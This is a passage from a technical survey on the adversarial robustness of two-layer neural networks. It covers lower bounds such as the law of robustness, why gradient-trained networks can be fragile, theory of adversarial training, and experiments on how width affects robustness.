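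In July 2026, Shmalo proved that no such trick works for two-layer networks with a piecewise linear activation. For ReLU, the theorem says that, with high probability, every network of width m that fits the data to within σ² − ε has

L ≥ cε √(n / ((m + 1) log(C(m + 1)nd/ε))),

where c and C are absolute constants. The inputs are uniform on the sphere with d ≥ 3, or Gaussian in a dimension above a multiple of log n. This is the conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj except for the logarithm. The logarithm is not negligible at realistic sizes. With m = 1,000 in the running example it is about 28, which reduces √(n/m) = 31.6 to about 6, before the unknown constant c.

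The difficulty is that huge weights can produce a tame function. For any number A, however large,

A·ReLU(z) − A·ReLU(−z) − Az = 0, where z = w·x + b.

A grid over all possible weights would be infinite, so Shmalo's proof covers the functions instead. It begins by rewriting each network in a canonical form,

f(x) = v·x + c + α₁ReLU(u₁·x − t₁) + α₂ReLU(u₂·x − t₂) + …,

in which every uⱼ has length 1 and no two units fold along the same hyperplane. To get there, rescale each weight vector to length 1 and move the scale factor into the output weight. The identity ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z turns units around so that those with the same fold have the same direction and can merge. Units whose folds miss the region are linear or zero there, and the linear ones go into v·x + c. The three terms in the example above merge into nothing.

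The central step is a rigidity lemma, which bounds each remaining coefficient by the slope of the whole function. Pick a point on fold j that lies on no other fold, and cross the fold at a right angle. Every other unit is linear near that point, so the slope of f jumps by exactly αⱼ. The slopes on both sides lie between −L and L, and therefore

|αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

Different folds can partly cancel elsewhere, but they can't cancel the jump at such a point. On the sphere the bound is |αⱼ|√(1 − tⱼ²) ≤ 2L, because the path across the fold must follow the surface. The sphere bound fails on a circle, where each fold is only two points and several units can cancel at all of them.

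The canonical parameters now lie in a bounded set that depends on L, m and d but not on the original weights. The bounds on the αⱼ also limit v and c. A grid over this set needs about e^(md) functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, and the counting argument of Bubeck and Sellke finishes the proof. The proof also yields a sharper statement, in which the number of distinct folds replaces m, so extra units that repeat existing folds don't help the network fit noisy labels smoothly.

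The lemma does not apply to smooth activations, because they have no folds. The two-unit network [ψ(t + h) − ψ(t)]/h approaches the derivative of ψ as h shrinks, so its slope can stay bounded while its output weights grow like 1/h. For these activations, Shmalo has results only at small widths. A network with m units and a linear term depends on x through at most m + 1 numbers. When n points on the sphere are projected to m + 1 dimensions, some with opposite labels end up close together, so fitting them requires a steep slope. For m = 1, this proves the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation, without a logarithmic factor, provided n is larger than about d log n.

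Several parts of the problem are still open:

- whether the logarithm can go, which for widths slightly below n Shmalo reduces to a single unproved estimate;
- whether the bound holds for smooth activations at larger widths;
- whether two-layer networks can achieve √(n/m) at all widths between n/d and n.

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) proves a matching upper bound for a simplified model of wide two-layer networks whose weights stay near their random starting values. The activation must be even, ψ(−t) = ψ(t), and the paper's measure of sensitivity differs slightly from the Lipschitz constant.

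### Other distributions of inputs

Most of the law's strength in high dimension comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and consider every distribution on a bounded region. Their bound for networks with p parameters of polynomial size is of order √(n/p), without the factor d, so it is weak once p exceeds n. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for functions with any number of parameters, but n^(1/d) is only about 1.01 when n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000.

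*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers distributions whose tails fall off exponentially instead of like a Gaussian's. The original lower bound on the slope, √(nd/p), still holds as long as p times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61n. For larger networks the bound drops to about n√d/p, and Peter constructs data for which this weakening is unavoidable when p is far above n. Under the weaker bound, a constant slope requires about n√d parameters instead of nd. The requirement of one unit per example therefore depends partly on the data being spherical or Gaussian.

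The choice of squared loss matters less. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues extended the law to a broad family of losses, including the common ones for classification.

### Steep places and nearby errors

As the first width-2 example showed, the decision at an input can be robust even if the score is steep elsewhere. In high dimension, this can be true of nearly every input at once. Adding one unit, 10,000·ReLU(x₁ − 0.9), to the cap network above raises its Lipschitz constant from at most 10 to more than 4,000. The new unit is zero wherever the first coordinate is below 0.9, and fewer than one in 10³⁷ points of the sphere are within 0.5 of the region where it is active, so decisions within 0.5 of practically every input are unchanged.

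Average steepness is no better a guide. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the labels even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. The cap network does this because its million caps together cover less than 10⁻³⁵⁰ of the sphere and its score is flat everywhere else.

However, the counting argument also works on robustness directly, without mentioning slope. Fix a classifier and consider the inputs around which it is positive on the whole ball of radius r, and those around which it is negative on the whole ball. The two sets are at least 2r apart, so by isoperimetry one of them has probability at most about e^(−dr²/2). With balanced labels, the chance that the classifier robustly memorizes n random examples is therefore at most about e^(−ndr²/4). If the network can represent N classifiers, robust memorization at radius r is very unlikely unless

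log N ≥ ndr²/4.

With p parameters of 32 bits each, log N is at most about 22p. In the running example, a network of width 1,000 therefore can't robustly memorize the data at any radius above about 0.3, roughly half of R. At larger radii, some training example must have a misclassified point within that radius, whatever the scale or slope of the score. At width 4,000, the bound allows a radius of 0.6 and is no longer a useful limit. Because the bound counts bits, it also doesn't cover weights of unlimited precision.

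### A law for classifiers

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant by class stability S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their main theorem concerns a finite family of classifiers and defines p as the logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. It assumes that

- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and fill a bounded, connected region;
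- the set of inputs that each classifier calls positive is closed;
- p is at least n, and n is large enough compared with 1/ε²;
- even the best classifier in the family has a true error rate of at least ε.

Then, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least ε below that best error rate satisfies

S < max{ (3K/ε)√(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6K/ε)) },

where K is an absolute constant. With p ≈ n, class stability is at most of order 1/√d. Keeping it constant as d grows takes p of order nd. Networks stored with finite precision form a finite family, so the theorem applies to them with p equal to the total number of bits times 0.69.

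For continuous parameters, class stability is not enough. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w·tanh(x), whose boundary is always at 0. Changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 flips every decision, so a grid of parameters cannot represent the whole family. Their second theorem therefore uses the average of |f(x)|/L, which they call normalized co-stability. A high value also needs about nd parameters, but normalized co-stability is only a lower bound on the class stability S, so a network too small to have a high value could still have a boundary far from most inputs.

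The finite version limits the true distance, but on a single sphere, high stability means that nearly every input gets the same label. The signed distance to the boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so isoperimetry keeps it within about 1/√d of its average almost everywhere. If S is much larger than 1/√d, the signed distance therefore has the same sign at nearly every input. For S = 0.5, d = 1,000 and c = 1, the rarer class contains at most about 5 inputs in 10¹⁴. The cap network is an example if a score of zero counts as positive. It has a class stability of about 0.9 and fits a million random labels, but it classifies practically every new input as positive.

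Among classifiers that split the sphere into equal halves, the most stable is a hyperplane through the centre, with S ≈ 0.8/√d, or 0.025 for d = 1,000, however many parameters the network has. On one sphere, nd parameters can therefore make a classifier stable only if it gives almost every input the same label. The theorem is more relevant to data made of several well-separated clusters that each satisfy isoperimetry, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to such mixtures. A stable classifier can then assign different classes to different clusters, and it needs the extra parameters to memorize noisy labels within them.

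### Data without label noise

All these laws assume that the classifier fits noise, or at least does better on the training set than any member of its family can do on new data. Without noise, a small network can fit any number of examples smoothly. For example, the network of width 4,800 for two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions has a slope of about 8 when scaled so that its scores are close to 1 and −1. With 50 million training examples, √(n/m) is about 100, but the law doesn't apply because the distance to the origin determines the label.

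Bubeck and Sellke's bound is weaker when the labels have little noise. If 1% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, the noise variance is about 0.04, and the factor ε/σ in the bound is about 0.2 for an exact fit. The bound applies only when the training error is below the noise level. A network that ignores the flipped labels has a training error at that level, so the bound does not restrict its slope. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest stopping training once the training error reaches the noise level.

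They also apply the law to ImageNet, which has about 14 million images, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 or so values in an image. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite a measured dimension of about 40, which would make nd only 560 million, within the range of those existing networks. The estimate also treats the errors of good ordinary classifiers as label noise and applies a law about ℓ2 slopes to ℓ∞ attacks. It is too uncertain to show that those networks were too small to be robust.

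## Does training a wide network find a robust one?

Ordinary training can produce a fragile two-layer network even when a robust network of the same width fits the same data, and extra width doesn't prevent this. Adversarial training does better, provably reaching a low loss on attacked training examples when the network is wide enough. However, the guarantee covers only the attack used in training, and the proofs may need widths far beyond those of any real network.

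### Random weights

Training starts from random weights, and a network with random weights is already fragile. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

f(x) = [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + a₂ψ(w₂·x) + … + aₘψ(wₘ·x)] / √m,

where each aₖ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinates of each wₖ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so every weight vector has length about 1. The input x has length √d.

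The score is a sum of m random terms of size about 1/√m, so it is typically of order 1. Its gradient with respect to the input also has length of order 1. If ψ is smooth, the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. The network is therefore almost linear over a range much longer than the distance to the decision boundary, and a step of length about 1 along or against the gradient flips the sign of the score. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length.

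For ReLU, the standard deviation of the score and the length of the gradient are both about 0.71, so a step of length 1 is enough to change the sign of the score in about two-thirds of random networks. With d = 3,072, that is 1.8% of the input's length. For ReLU, the attacker can also step along a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ instead of the gradient at x. This direction is the same for every input, and the step is about √2 times as long.

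These results do not cover every width. For smooth activations, the width must grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, it must be at least a multiple of d·log²d and below about exp(d^0.24). With d = 3,072 and all constants set to 1, no width meets both ReLU conditions, so the theorem concerns much larger d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had already covered narrow ReLU networks, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. ReLU widths close to d and exponentially large widths remain. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves the weaker result that, as d and m both go to infinity, the necessary change becomes a vanishing share of the input's length, though not necessarily as small as 1/√d of it.

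Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with the images scaled to Euclidean norm 28. For most of the 1,000 images tested, a change of a few units in norm flipped the answer. The random model predicts this scale, but it can't explain the result by itself because training changes the weights.

### What ordinary training converges to

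Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analyse two-layer ReLU networks without the output constant c at the end of training. They train all the weights and biases by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic loss or the exponential loss e^(−y·f(x)), where the label y is 1 or −1.

Multiplying all the weights and biases of such a network by α multiplies its score by α² and changes no decision. Once every training example is classified correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow without bound while their proportions converge. By a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, the limiting proportions satisfy the first-order optimality conditions for minimising the sum of the squares of all weights and biases subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example.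 This preference for small weights is called an implicit bias because the loss has no term that penalises large weights.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights give the largest distance from the examples to the boundary, so the bias favours robustness. In a two-layer network it can do the opposite. Take d examples, where example j has √d in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, and make the first half positive and the second half negative. With d = 3,072, any two examples are √(2d) ≈ 78 apart, so R ≈ 39.2. The following three networks all have scores of exactly 1 and −1 on the examples:

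- Network A adds the units yⱼ·ReLU(2xⱼ/√d − 1), one for each coordinate xⱼ.
- Network B adds the units yⱼ·ReLU(xⱼ/√d).
- Network C has two units, ReLU((sum of the first d/2 coordinates)/√d) minus ReLU((sum of the rest)/√d).

| Network | Width | Sum of squared weights and biases | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,072 | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| B | 3,072 | 111 | 1.4 |
| C | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

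The sums take into account that weight can be shifted between a unit's two layers without changing the function. Vardi and colleagues use networks A and B to explain their theorem. In network A, only one unit is active near each example, and keeping the others off until a coordinate has changed by √d/2 requires large biases. Network B avoids these large biases, but each example then lies exactly on the folds of all the other units, so small increases in 1,536 coordinates turn on every unit of the opposite sign at once. Network C reduces the sum further.

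The theorem makes this general. Suppose that

- all n training inputs have length √d;
- n is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two of them;
- each class contains at least a share c of the examples.

Then for every network of any width that satisfies the optimality conditions, there is a single vector z, of length at most a constant times √d/(c√n), that changes the predicted class of every example. Subtracting z from any positive example lowers its score to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative example raises its score to 1 or above. Yet if no dot product exceeds d/2 in absolute value, there is a network of width n that is robust at ℓ2 radius √d/8. Since R is about √(d/2) for nearly perpendicular inputs, the trained network's ρ falls at least as fast as 1/√n, while the robust network's ρ stays at about 0.18 or more.

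The vector z is a multiple of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ. The optimality conditions make every hidden weight vector a combination of training inputs. Units with positive output weights point toward positive examples and away from negative ones, and units with negative output weights do the reverse. Subtracting z from a positive example therefore lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit. Some negative units may be off at the example, but the conditions keep them close to the threshold where they turn on. The first part of the change turns them on, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

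With d = 3,072, the limit on n allows 1,024 exactly perpendicular inputs but only about eight random ones. An extended version allows any number of examples if those with a score of exactly 1 or −1 meet the conditions, but it guarantees small flipping changes only for those examples. In experiments with random inputs and labels, Vardi and colleagues found that the theorem's direction worked far beyond the proven range, with up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 for d = 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest margin, and one change much shorter than √d flipped all of those. Results differed little between widths of 100 and 8,000. They trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate as they went, so the networks were much closer to the theoretical limit than most trained networks are.

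### Clustered data and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and larger datasets. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Inputs spread around each centre with a standard deviation of σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The training set needs about k·ln²d examples, enough to include every cluster.

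At any width, if gradient flow gets the average loss below 1/n, the network it converges to classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. But if each label covers at least a fixed share of the clusters, adding or subtracting a single vector, depending on the label, changes the classification of nearly all of them. The length of this vector is at most a constant times √(d/k). A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate, and changes of up to √d/8 don't alter its classification of nearly all new inputs. For large k, the trained network is therefore much less robust than another network of the same width.

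A linear classifier shows where the factor √k comes from. Adding up the k cluster directions, each multiplied by the sign of its label, gives a linear classifier that separates the clusters. With a margin of about 1, its slope is about √(k/d), because it responds to changes in all k directions. The robust network responds to only one direction near any input, so its slope is about 4/√d for any number of clusters. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks are also sensitive to all the cluster directions, although they are not linear.

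The data contain enough information to avoid this fragility. If the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, the nearest-neighbour rule is accurate on the same training set and withstands input changes of order √d. The fragility comes from the combination of network, loss and training method.

The theorem applies to data in very high dimensions. For tight clusters with exactly perpendicular centres and d = 3,072, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, so √k is at most 3. For σ = 1, even two clusters require d of about 1.4 million. The proof shows that increasing width doesn't always make ordinary training robust, but it doesn't show that image classifiers are fragile for the same reason.

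### Adversarial training in very wide networks

Adversarial training is meant to lower the robust loss, the average loss on the training examples under the worst perturbations within the radius. Its progress is hard to analyse because the attack's perturbations change whenever the weights do.

The known proofs avoid this difficulty by using very wide networks. When thousands of units share the work, each weight vector has to move only slightly to change the score, and few units switch on or off. With the biases and output weights fixed, the network is then close to

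f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + the sum of aₖ(wₖ − wₖ⁰)·x over the units that were active at x before training,

where f₀ is the initial network and wₖ⁰ is the initial weight vector. The right-hand side is linear in the weights wₖ. This is the kernel regime. Training on the squared loss amounts to predicting with a weighted sum of similarities K(x, xᵢ) between the new input and the training inputs, and the function K, called the neural tangent kernel, stays fixed during training.

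*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) combines this linearity with a result from online learning, where an opponent chooses a new loss function in each round and the learner takes one gradient step. If the losses are convex, the learner's average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed choice of weights. Here the opponent is the attack. If some network near the starting point has a low robust loss, its loss is low against the attack in every round. The learner's average loss must then also become low, and so at least one network visited during training has a low loss under the attack.

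For two-layer networks, the theorem assumes that the activation is smooth with bounded slope and that both the original and perturbed inputs have length 1. It also assumes that the perturbation regions of examples with different labels don't overlap, and that the kernel method can fit the labels throughout these regions. If the weights must move a distance W to reach a robust network, a width of order W⁴/ε² is enough to reduce the loss under the attack to ε.

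The bound doesn't limit W, which can be exponential in d. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) state in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* that the required width is (1/ε) to a power proportional to d in the case Gao and colleagues work out explicitly, with activation ReLU(t)². The proof has to approximate a general function of d variables with random units, so it again needs the large width that arbitrary functions require in high dimension.

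Zhang and colleagues avoid this cost by choosing a simpler function to approximate. They use ReLU and again require inputs of length 1. Every two training examples, including those in the same class, must be at least Δ apart in ℓ2. Their target is

g(x) = y₁q(x₁·x) + y₂q(x₂·x) + … + yₙq(xₙ·x),

where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when its input is near 1 and close to 0 for smaller inputs. If x is within r of example i, the dot product xᵢ·x is at least 1 − r²/2. For every other example it is at most 1 − (Δ − r)²/2. The gap between these two values is s/2, where s = Δ(Δ − 2r), and q has to drop from 1 to 0 within it. A narrow gap requires a polynomial of high degree, which in turn requires a wide network. The sufficient width is polynomial in d and in (n/ε)^(1/s), and so is the number of training steps.

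If s is fixed, this bound is polynomial in n and d. For random inputs of the kind they consider, Δ ≈ 1.22, and r = 0.05 gives s ≈ 1.4. But the exponent 1/s grows quickly when examples are close together. With Δ = 0.2 and the same r, s is 0.02 and the exponent is 50. A loss of ε = 1/n guarantees that every attacked example has the right sign, but with 50,000 examples this makes (n/ε)^50 about 10⁴⁷⁰. When the closest examples have different labels, s = 4R²(1 − ρ), so the bound also becomes useless as ρ approaches 1.

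Both theorems measure the loss only against the attack used in training. An attack that leaves every input unchanged meets their definitions, and adversarial training against it is ordinary training, so a low loss against it is no evidence of robustness. If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, the theorems do guarantee a low robust loss, but finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is hard. The guarantees also cover only the training examples, and they show only that some network reached during training has low loss, which may not be the final one. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) cites a proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training of very wide networks eventually makes them less robust.

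### Robust training as a convex problem

Fixing in advance which units are active on which examples makes robust training convex, so that every local minimum is a global one. Unlike in the kernel regime, the weights can then move as far as they need to. Write each hidden unit as s·ReLU(u·x + b), where s is 1 or −1 and the size of the output weight is part of u and b. Choose the examples on which the unit is active, and require it to keep its state on the whole ℓ2 ball of radius r around every example:

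- u·xᵢ + b ≥ r‖u‖ if the unit is active on example i;
- u·xᵢ + b ≤ −r‖u‖ if it is not.

Both conditions are convex in u and b. They make the network linear on each ball, so the lowest value of yᵢf(x) on the ball around xᵢ is exactly

yᵢf(xᵢ) − r‖v‖,

where v is the sum of the vectors s·u over the active units. This worst-case margin is a concave function of the parameters. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is therefore convex, and a standard solver can minimise it without an attack algorithm.

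In the example with d perpendicular inputs, we can give each input its own unit, active only there. Network A then meets the conditions at every radius below √d/2. With r = 27 and d = 3,072, the solver must find a network that is robust around all the training examples. The smaller-weight networks B and C fail at radii of 1.4 and 1.0, respectively.

The difficulty is choosing the activity patterns. Two units with the same pattern and the same s can merge into one without changing the network on any of the balls, so one unit of each sign per possible pattern is always enough. A hyperplane can divide 100 points in general position in the plane in 9,902 ways, which is manageable. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, there are about 10⁵⁰¹² ways. In practice one has to select a few patterns, so the solution is optimal only for that selection. The conditions also exclude some robust networks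 because their units switch inside a ball, such as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) around 0.

### Early stopping in the kernel regime

Ordinary training in the kernel regime can be robust if it stops early enough. Hou and colleagues prove this for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and below, and each training value is the true function f* plus random noise. Their adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared error

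|f(x′) − f*(x)|²

over all x′ within ℓ2 distance r of a new input x.

The smoothness of f* determines how low this risk can be. Let s now be the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that f* has in a mean-square sense. If s is greater than d/2 and at least 1, a wide network trained by gradient flow and stopped at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) has an adversarial risk of at most a constant times

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r².

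No method can improve on this rate for all functions of the same smoothness. The first term is the usual error in learning from n noisy examples. The second is unavoidable because f* itself can change over a distance r.

If training continues forever, it reaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which has the smallest kernel norm of all functions that fit every noisy value exactly. If the noise is Gaussian and n·r^d goes to infinity, the interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(n·r^d) for large n, so it grows without limit as data accumulate. This happens because n·r^d is, up to a constant, the number of training inputs within r of a typical new input, and the attacker can move the new input to the one with the largest noise. With d = 2 and r = 0.05, about 79 of 10,000 training inputs are in range, and the largest squared noise among them is typically about 7 times the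 noise variance. With a million training inputs, it is about 15 times the variance.

This explanation requires only that the function fits the noise, so the problem isn't specific to kernels and affects any method that fits every noisy value. Hou and colleagues also consider a kernel with an added narrow spike. Its interpolant becomes accurate on average as n grows, but its adversarial risk still diverges. This interpolant is a learned version of the earlier network with narrow spikes.

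Finite training is enough to cause the damage, because the lower bound holds after time n^(1+6/d). For d = 10, n = 10,000 and s = 5.5, that is about 2.5 million, while the recommended stopping time is about 125 (ignoring constants). In experiments on synthetic data and on a medical dataset with ten variables, the adversarial risk fell and then rose.

The theorems assume at least two hidden layers, so they don't cover the two-layer networks considered here, which have only one. However, an experiment with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units and ten training examples in one dimension shows the same fall and rise. The smoothness condition is also strict in high dimension, since s would have to exceed 1,536 for small colour images.

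### Regimes without noise

In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) remove noise by assuming unlimited training data. Their inputs are Gaussian, the target is a quadratic function of x, and m and d grow in a fixed ratio. They measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the network's gradient, divided by the same average for the target. They measure error by the mean squared test error, divided by the error of always predicting 0.

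With ψ(t) = t² and trained hidden weights, the test error and the sensitivity add up to 1. For the target ‖x‖² − d, both are ½ at width d/2, while at width d the error is 0 and the sensitivity is 1. The sum is also 1 for this target in the kernel regime if the model omits the initial function f₀. With random hidden weights and trained output weights, the sum approaches 1 when the width is much larger than d.

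In what Dohmatob and Bietti call a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, the less sensitive networks are those that learn less of the target. For example, a network that always outputs 0 has a sensitivity of 0. None of these models is more sensitive than its target, so the trade-off does not explain why accurate classifiers are fragile.

They also conclude that including f₀ in the kernel-regime model increases the sensitivity without affecting the test error, especially if the initial weights are large. As stated, this cannot be right when m ≥ d, because the test error is then zero. The network and the target are both quadratic, so if their values match, their slopes must match too. The initial weights can matter only if training leaves some part of them unchanged.

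### Directions perpendicular to the data

Training finds a non-robust network when the training inputs lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Each gradient step changes a hidden weight vector by a linear combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) shows that the trained network has large gradients in these perpendicular directions and that small ℓ2 changes to the input along them flip its decisions. Starting from smaller weights makes the network more robust in these directions, as does ℓ2 regularization, which shrinks the perpendicular part of the weights.

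Averaging over many networks is another remedy. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and it predicts with the average over all of them. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide Bayesian network the expected gradient of the loss is zero in every direction perpendicular to the data. They assume that

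- the data lie in a linear subspace, and there is enough of it for the network to reach zero loss there;
- the weights have Gaussian distributions before training;
- the activation has bounded derivatives.

Each network in the average may still be fragile. The gradients cancel because every set of weights has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite perpendicular gradient.

The average prediction of an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian weights is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ), each of which depends only on the lengths of x and xᵢ and on their dot product. Moving x perpendicular to the data leaves every dot product unchanged and hardly affects the length of x, so the average prediction barely changes. A step of 1% of the length, for example, increases the length by only 0.005%. The same is true of the kernel limit of an ordinary network whose initial function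 is zero, so the benefit comes from removing the random initial function, which can be done without Bayesian training.

A zero gradient protects against attacks that follow the gradient, but it doesn't guarantee any particular robustness radius. For example, the score 1 − 100t² has zero slope at t = 0 but changes sign at t = 0.1. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, Bortolussi and colleagues found that finite Bayesian networks were also more resistant than ordinary networks to attacks that don't use gradients.

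The theorem doesn't cover changes within the data subspace, which contains the vector z of Vardi and colleagues because z is a combination of training inputs. Under their assumptions, the same z flips the predictions of every network that gradient flow can converge to. If each of these networks is scaled so that its smallest margin is 1, z therefore also flips the predictions of the average of any number of them.

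## What happens to robustness in experiments when networks are made wider?

In most experiments, wider networks are more robust, but the gains shrink quickly and depend on how training is tuned. Few experiments use two-layer networks, and those measure the slope of the score, not accuracy under attack. Nearly all measurements of robust accuracy come from deep convolutional networks, so they test the theorems about two-layer networks only indirectly.

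### Two-layer networks fitted to random labels

In the paper that proposed the law of robustness, Bubeck and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs of length about 1 with random labels of 1 or −1. They kept only the networks that fit the labels. As a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant L, they used the largest gradient norm across 1,000 new random inputs.

In one experiment, n ranged from 100 to 2,000, d from about 50 to n, and the width m from about 10 to n. Across 906 trained networks, the steepest gradient grew roughly linearly with √(n/m). A second experiment fixed n at 10,000 and raised d from 10 to 5,000. With m = n, the steepest gradient stayed roughly constant. With m = 10n/d, which falls from 10,000 units to 20 as d rises, it grew linearly with √d, as the law predicts, because √(n/m) is then √(d/10).

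The stand-in can only underestimate L, because the steepest point may lie between the sampled inputs. The rise for narrow networks is therefore convincing, but the flat line for wide networks is weaker evidence. In high dimension, for example, this test would measure a slope of 0 for the network with one small cap per example, although its slope on the caps is about 10.

Shmalo searched for smooth networks more directly, by penalizing the sum of |aₖ|‖wₖ‖ over the units during training. This sum is an upper bound on L. The data were 192 random points on the unit sphere in 24 dimensions, again with random labels, and each network had to reach a mean squared error below ½. The measured slope is the steepest gradient along the sphere found among the data points and 6,000 random points.

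| Width m | Mean squared error | Measured slope | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.152 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 0.136 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 0.128 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

Every slope lies above √(n/m), which is consistent with the law. But making the network sixteen times as wide lowered the slope by only 14%, while √(n/m) fell by 75%. Part of the reason is that the closest two points with different labels are typically about 0.8 apart, so a function that fits both exactly needs a slope of about 2.5 at any width. Shmalo also notes that the penalty is only a proxy for L and that the optimisation stopped short of the true minimum.

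The theorem already gives the lower bound for every ReLU network, up to a logarithmic factor. Experiments could add evidence on whether two-layer networks of intermediate width can get down to √(n/m). Bubeck and colleagues' plots suggest that they can, but Shmalo's trained networks did not get that low.

Smooth networks exist at large widths. Shmalo also tested the explicit network with two units per example, for n from 100 to 800 and d = 2n. It fitted every label, and its measured slope was 2.65 each time.

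### Ordinary training on images

In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues measured class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Their networks are deep, and the fully connected ones have four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide. They trained these on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial training until training accuracy reached 99%, using five random seeds. For each test image, they ran several ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest change that altered the predicted class.

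On CIFAR-10, class stability rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy followed the same pattern but reached only about 50%, so class stability also averages over the many images that these networks misclassify even without an attack. Convolutional networks also became more stable as width increased from 128 to 1,024.

As width increased on MNIST, the networks with four hidden layers became steadily more stable, but those with eight at first became less stable. Von Berg and colleagues attribute this initial drop to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the training set to reach 99%, and the widest needed only two. Further training keeps increasing the margins, so the narrow networks had an advantage. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose across the whole range of widths.

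The attacks failed on fewer than a tenth of the images, mainly for the widest networks, and the paper recorded a distance of 2 for each failure. It calls the averages conservative lower bounds. That is right only if no smaller harmful change exists. If the attacks simply work less well on wide networks, the averages overstate how stable those networks are.

Under the paper's law for classifiers, a network needs on the order of nd parameters to fit noisy labels and also be stable. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, while the widest network with eight hidden layers has about 36 million parameters. A rise in stability with width is consistent with the law in this range, but the law only sets an upper bound on stability and does not imply that training gets near it.

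Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, trained networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers of weights and widths from 16 to 16,384. They measured how far a random step within a small ℓ2 ball moves the output on average, as estimated from the gradient. With He initialization, a standard way to choose the random starting weights, this sensitivity first rose with width and then fell, at every depth. With much smaller starting weights, which take training out of the kernel regime, two-layer networks were less sensitive, and their sensitivity fell steadily with width.

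A classifier with low sensitivity in this sense is not necessarily robust. In 784 dimensions, a random change moves a nearly linear score about 35 times less than the worst change of the same size. The measure also does not account for the margin, so dividing every score by 32 divides the sensitivity by 32 without changing any decision.

Before training, the paper's LeCun and He initializations at depth 10 differ only in the scale of the scores. LeCun initialization gives the weights half the variance of He initialization, so each of the ten layers makes the score smaller by a factor of √2 relative to He. After training, sensitivity fell with depth under LeCun initialization and rose with depth under He initialization. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the effect of depth depends on initialization, but differences in the size of the scores may explain part of that dependence.

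### Adversarial training

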